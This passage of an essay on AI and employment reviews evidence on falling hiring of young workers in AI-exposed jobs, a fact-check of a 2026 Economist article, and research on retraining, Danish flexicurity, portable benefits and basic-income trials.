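Young workers have done much worse. Since 2022, employment among those aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and risen by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. This gap, the study's headline figure, was 15% a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed jobs grew by about 10%.

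This gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer beginners. Young workers in exposed jobs left or lost them no faster than other young workers, and base pay hardly changed. Job losses of this kind are easy to miss because a firm announces no redundancies when it decides not to advertise a post.

The study also directly tests complementarity, using data Anthropic publishes on how people use its model Claude. The data separate conversations in which users hand over a task from those in which they work on it with the model. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over. Occupations where they worked with the model showed no such pattern, and employment of workers over 40 tended to grow there. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge that people can learn from textbooks, which is most of what a new graduate offers, and makes knowledge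 gained from experience more valuable. If they are right, Autor's mechanism is helping experienced staff and hurting beginners. That could also become a problem for employers, since people usually gain experience by starting in a junior job.

It is uncertain how much of the gap is due to AI, and the researchers do not claim to have measured AI's causal effect. The gap in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is about 18 percentage points. It falls to about nine when they allow for the share of graduates in each occupation. When they also allow for interest rates and remote work, it falls to eight, which is too small to distinguish reliably from zero. Something other than AI may therefore have hurt young graduates. But if AI mainly replaces what universities teach, allowing for education would remove part of the effect they are trying to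 measure. They also found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which suggests that the problem is not confined to graduates.

Another reason for caution is that employment in exposed and less exposed occupations was already moving differently before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The ADP firms are also larger than average, and the gap among them is wider than in national surveys. But high interest rates cannot easily explain why the gap kept growing long after rates had peaked, or why it is concentrated where people hand tasks to AI. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers' hiring in the United States and Britain. AI seems likely to account for part of the gap, though probably not all 19%.

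AI executives have toned down their predictions. Newport reported in 2026 that OpenAI's Sam Altman is "delighted" to have been wrong about a "jobs apocalypse". Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had suggested that AI would automate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, now says it will replace large parts of jobs instead. This sounds like Standage's position, but when AI replaces large parts of a job, employment depends on how much more people buy.

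### The Economist returns to the subject

On January 26th 2026 The Economist published another optimistic article, which argued that AI would widen the scope of office jobs and make them more valuable. It cited American job growth over the previous three years, including a 21% rise in the number of paralegals. Bessen had already pointed out in 2018 that the number of paralegals grew while software was taking over the work of searching documents for lawsuits.

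*Fact-checking an AI optimist article in The Economist* (2026), a LessWrong post by a reader of the magazine, found a 2.6% fall in paralegal jobs between 2022 and 2025 in the official annual figures. The Economist told the reader that it had used a six-month moving average of monthly household survey data. Both methods are reasonable and both calculations may be correct, but the results differ by almost 24 percentage points, so the number of paralegals is too uncertain to support an argument either way.

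The reader also objected to the choice of occupations. The article's chart showed growth of about 30% for project-management specialists, a category that statisticians added only in 2018. The broader group of business and financial occupations, more than ten times as large, grew by less than 10%. Some of the apparent growth may come from people whose job titles changed.

The remaining objection was that the article gave no baseline. Computer and mathematical occupations grew by 9.8% between 2022 and 2025, compared with 20.5% between 2016 and 2019. Growth was slower in every occupation the reader compared. As the post acknowledges, technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic, so this does not show that AI was responsible. The ADP data allow a more informative comparison with less exposed jobs over the same years. Employment grew by 4% in the most exposed occupations and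 6% overall, a mild slowdown that gives The Economist some support. But growth rates for whole occupations, like those in the article, can't show whether employers have stopped hiring 23-year-olds.

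## The advice to governments on training and welfare

The Economist expected new jobs to replace the lost ones eventually, but it did not want governments to wait. In passages quoted by Wladawsky-Berger, it argued that the transition would probably be faster than in the 19th century, and that income inequality was already growing because new technology mostly made highly skilled people more productive. Existing workers would therefore need new skills, and schools would have to prepare children for workplaces full of AI.

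The Economist advised governments to teach new skills quickly, through lifelong learning, on-the-job training, online courses and video-game-style simulations. It also advised them to learn from Danish "flexicurity", which lets firms hire and fire easily and supports people while they retrain and look for work. Pensions, health care and other benefits, it argued, should follow the worker instead of being tied to an employer. The magazine cited John Stuart Mill, who had argued in the 1840s that there was no "more legitimate object of the legislator's care" than people whose livelihoods technology disrupts.

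### Retraining

The United States has run large retraining programmes since 1962, and the general ones have a poor record. In a national trial for the Department of Labor, the research firm Mathematica randomly assigned more than 34,000 job seekers to one of three sets of services between November 2011 and April 2013. Intensive help from staff raised earnings by 7 to 20% over the next 30 months, but funding for training did not seem to add anything. The result for training is inconclusive because only a minority of job seekers got an offer of funding and many in the comparison group found the money elsewhere.

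Jacobs (2025), in *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining*, describes worse results from Trade Adjustment Assistance, which retrains Americans who lose their jobs to foreign competition. Four years after losing their jobs, people in the programme were less likely to have work than similar people outside it, and they earned slightly less.

Training for a particular industry has done much better. These "sectoral" programmes find out which jobs local employers need to fill, screen applicants, teach the skills for those jobs and help people find work afterwards. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviewed four randomised evaluations of eight programmes, with 6,465 participants, mostly on low incomes and without degrees. Participants earned 14 to 38% more than the control groups in the year after training. Three of the evaluations followed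 people for at least five years, and the gains were still 12 to 34% at the last follow-up. Employers tend to provide too little of this training themselves, because a rival can hire away anyone with a recognised certificate.

The gains came mainly from better-paid jobs rather than higher employment. Year Up, for example, gives young adults six months of classes in information technology or finance, followed by a six-month internship. According to Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Year Up's Original Model* (2026), participants earned 30% more than the control group in the seventh year, but about 75% of both groups had work. Sectoral training therefore looks like a good way to address The Economist's worry about inequality, but there is much less evidence that it would prevent unemployment.

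It would also be hard to expand. Year Up chooses applicants who seem motivated and have manageable problems at home, and it costs about $28,290 per person, of which employers pay 59%. A cheaper version had no effect on earnings after three years. Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025) puts the cost of Per Scholas, which trains people in New York for jobs such as help-desk technician, at about $8,000 per person. It also reports that participants earned about 16% more over ten years, but that the yearly gain shrank to 5 or 6% in the last two years, too little to distinguish from chance. Jacobs's *AI & the Retraining Challenge* reports that the main federal scheme gives training vouchers to about 200,000 people a year at a cost of about $500 million. That is about $2,500 each, which may be one reason its results are worse.

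None of these trials singled out people who had lost work to AI. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. It compares people who received federally funded training between 2012 and 2024 with similar people who received only help with their job search. Among those whose previous occupations were highly exposed to AI, training raised earnings by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and by $3,000 in 2022–24. Customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks were among the most common of these occupations, according to an interview in the Harvard Gazette (2025).

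Most of the improvement came from moving into jobs that were less exposed to AI. An earlier version of the paper, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), found that people who trained for AI-intensive work gained 29% less than those who chose more general training. So far, displaced workers seem to have done better by moving away from AI than by learning skills that complement it, the course The Economist had expected them to take.

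These figures are less reliable than those from the randomised trials, because people who sign up for a course may be more determined than those who don't, and the researchers cannot see that difference. The earlier version also attributed the gains to the years when employers were most desperate for staff, so training may work less well in a slump, when more people need it.

Many workers exposed to AI may manage without a government training course. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (2026) covers 356 occupations, which employ about 96% of American workers, and finds that the occupations most exposed to AI generally employ people who are relatively well placed to change jobs. But it compares people who already have an occupation, and the clearest fall in employment since 2022 is among young people trying to enter one.

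American programmes have taken up little of The Economist's advice about teaching methods. Jacobs reports that less than 10% of training in the main federal scheme in 2023–24 included paid work on the job, and only 2% included an apprenticeship. Just 7% takes place entirely online. Caution about online courses is understandable, since many early ones put classroom lessons on a screen and disappointed nearly everyone. The choice of jobs is harder to defend, because about 40% of participants train for low-paid support roles, such as nursing assistant, that employers find hard to fill but that often don't lead to better jobs.

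### Flexicurity and portable benefits

Denmark built its system in stages. *The "Danish model"* (Larsen, 2026) dates the flexible labour market to 1899, unemployment insurance to 1969–70 and active labour market policy, which means helping and pushing unemployed people into work, to 1995. According to the labour-market agency STAR, the law gives Danish workers relatively little protection against dismissal, though collective agreements add some. A firm that buys a machine can therefore dismiss workers, who then receive a fairly generous income and help from the authorities to retrain or look for a job.

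CORE Econ's *Unemployment, wages, and inequality* explains that this help follows the principle of "right and duty": unemployed people have a right to support and a duty to work towards finding a new job. According to Larsen, courses under this policy improve people's skills, and having to take part gives them a reason to find work sooner.

Danish spells of unemployment are typically short, though high taxes help to pay for the system, according to Sustainable Governance Indicators' *Economic Sustainability*. Even a government willing to raise the money would find the system difficult to copy. *Civic Attitudes and the Design of Labor Market Institutions* (Algan and Cahuc, 2006) argues that it depends on public spirit, because generous benefits are affordable only if most people don't claim them when they could be working. Algan and Cahuc doubted that continental and Mediterranean Europe could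 rely on this. If they are right, a country that copies the Danish rules may spend as much as Denmark without getting the same results.

Denmark itself has become less generous. When it cut the maximum benefit period to two years, 30,000 people lost their benefits, far more than expected, according to The Copenhagen Post's *The Danish model* (2015). A more recent reform reduces funding for help to the unemployed. All Things Nordic's *Labour reform in Denmark does not help the unemployed find jobs* (2025) reports that the trade union HK objects to the cuts. HK argues that job-centre advisers know local employers and can help people who would otherwise not find work, so cutting the advisers could cost more than it saves.

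OECD's *Reforms of Active Labour Market Policies to meet evolving labour market needs* (2026) reports that almost two-thirds of the organisation's member countries have reformed these policies in the past 16 years. Finland, Iceland and Poland launched reforms in 2025, and Australia, Denmark and the United Kingdom were preparing theirs. This does not mean that they are adopting flexicurity. In OECD's *Unemployment, sickness and disability benefits*, which deals partly with ways to save money, governments mostly describe stricter eligibility and lower benefits, often with a requirement to train or look for work, so they seem more interested in claimants' duties than in their rights.

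Portable benefits matter most where people depend on an employer for them, as many Americans do for health insurance. Someone with a sick child may stay in a declining trade because a better job elsewhere doesn't include insurance. If the insurance belongs to the worker, changing jobs becomes less risky. This would suit an economy in which people have to move more often, but it doesn't create jobs or help graduates who can't find their first one.

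### Basic income

The main rival proposal in 2016 was a basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of income or work. Its supporters included Erik Brynjolfsson, a co-author of the later payroll study of young workers. McGahey's *Robots, Universal Basic Income, and the Welfare State* reports that Brynjolfsson thought it would eventually be necessary, while many labour economists doubted that robots would destroy enough jobs to justify it. On June 5th 2016, 77% of Swiss voters rejected a constitutional amendment to introduce a basic income, according to KIHASA's *Global Social Policy Brief* (2016).

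The Economist had argued against a basic income the day before the Swiss vote, in an article called "Basically flawed". The magazine calculated that America could pay everyone about $10,000 a year if it taxed as heavily as Germany and abolished its other welfare programmes. It also feared that the stigma of not working would fade and that large parts of society could drift into idleness. Kate McFarland of the basic-income network BIEN replied that a basic income would reduce poverty, let people care for relatives or study, and give workers more bargaining power with employers, whether or not robots took anyone's job.

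Finland ran the first basic-income experiment that was nationwide, set up by law and randomised. In 2017 and 2018 it paid €560 a month to 2,000 people drawn from those on unemployment benefit. They did not have to look for work, and they kept the money if they found a job. VATT, a Finnish institute, evaluated the effect on employment, and its *Results of the basic income experiment* reports none overall in the first year. Between November 2017 and October 2018 recipients worked 78 days on average, six more than the control group. Stricter rules for unemployment benefit came in during that period and affected the two groups differently, so the basic income may not have caused the difference. Recipients also reported less depression and loneliness and more satisfaction with their lives.

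The payment in the Finnish trial replaced a benefit of the same size, so the trial mainly tested whether people would work more if they could keep the payment after finding a job. In *Removing Welfare Traps*, Verho, Kanninen and Hämäläinen (2021) calculated that the share of earnings a recipient lost to taxes and lower benefits on taking a full-time job fell by 23 percentage points. This large change in incentives made hardly any difference to employment.

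The American trial tested what happens when people have more money. OpenResearch, a non-profit laboratory founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, ran it (The 19th, 2024). In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) studied 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 on low incomes in Texas and Illinois. For three years, 1,000 of them received $1,000 a month, which raised household income by about 40%, and the rest received $50.

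People with the larger payment worked one or two hours a week less, and their partners cut back by about as much. The share of recipients in the labour market was 4.1 percentage points lower than in the control group. Not counting the payments, each recipient's income was about $1,800 a year lower, and the household earned about 28 cents less for every dollar it received. Recipients mostly used the extra time for leisure. They did not find better jobs, and there was no significant increase in degrees or new businesses. Wellbeing improved in the first year and then returned to the level of the control group.

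These results come from the January 2026 revision of the paper. They contradict the hope that cash payments would let people hold out for better work, but they don't show people leaving work in large numbers either. In a German trial, Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Income and Labor Supply*, found no fall in employment among people who received €1,200 a month for three years. The trial had only 122 recipients, according to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*, so it could easily have missed a fall as small as the American one.

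The Economist's prediction about stigma remains untested. Someone who gets a payment for three years, while most of their friends do not, has good reason to stay in work. A permanent payment to everyone could change attitudes in ways that a trial cannot detect, and the taxes needed to fund it might also affect how much people work. But people working less is a problem mainly while employers need them. If AI greatly reduced the demand for labour, a modest fall in hours would be one of the less worrying consequences.

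### Will there be jobs to retrain for?

The main objection to The Economist's advice is that retraining helps only if machines leave enough work for people. The futurist website dw2blog predicts that most people will be unable to compete, however hard they study, because machines will also have creativity, compassion and common sense. Jacobs argues more narrowly that even if there are plenty of jobs, there may not be enough good ones, and sectoral training may change who gets them without adding to their number. Training providers also struggle to predict demand, so people often move from one vulnerable occupation to another. The American programme of 1962 typically trained women for clerical jobs, which are now among the most exposed to AI.

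The objection would be decisive if AI were about to take over nearly all work, but training can be worthwhile even if the new skill is useful only briefly. Per Scholas cost $5,754 per person at the time of its second trial, and participants earned an average of $4,200 a year more over the following decade, enough to cover the cost in less than a year and a half. Year Up would take about three and a half years to cover its cost if participants gained $8,251 every year, as they did in the seventh year. So retraining makes sense under most forecasts short of full automation if the courses are good, and short courses are less risky than long ones when nobody knows how long a job will last.

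Governments would still need to support people whom retraining doesn't help. Jacobs argues for policies that protect workers whether AI spreads slowly or displaces them quickly, and thinks it may be time to reconsider whether benefits should depend on employment. Governments could protect workers through wage insurance, shorter hours or basic income, among other measures, but these cost money even if the feared job losses never happen.

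Jacobs, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, also suggests that AI companies help governments forecast which jobs are at risk, using tests of what their models can do and data on how people use them. He wants randomised trials of training for workers displaced by AI, and experiments with AI tutors. The Trump administration has proposed merging the main federal training programmes into a single fund called "Make America Skilled Again". This could replace much of the existing training with apprenticeships, which would be closer to The Economist's advice to train people on the job. It could also cut funding significantly, which is worrying because Year Up's cheaper version failed.
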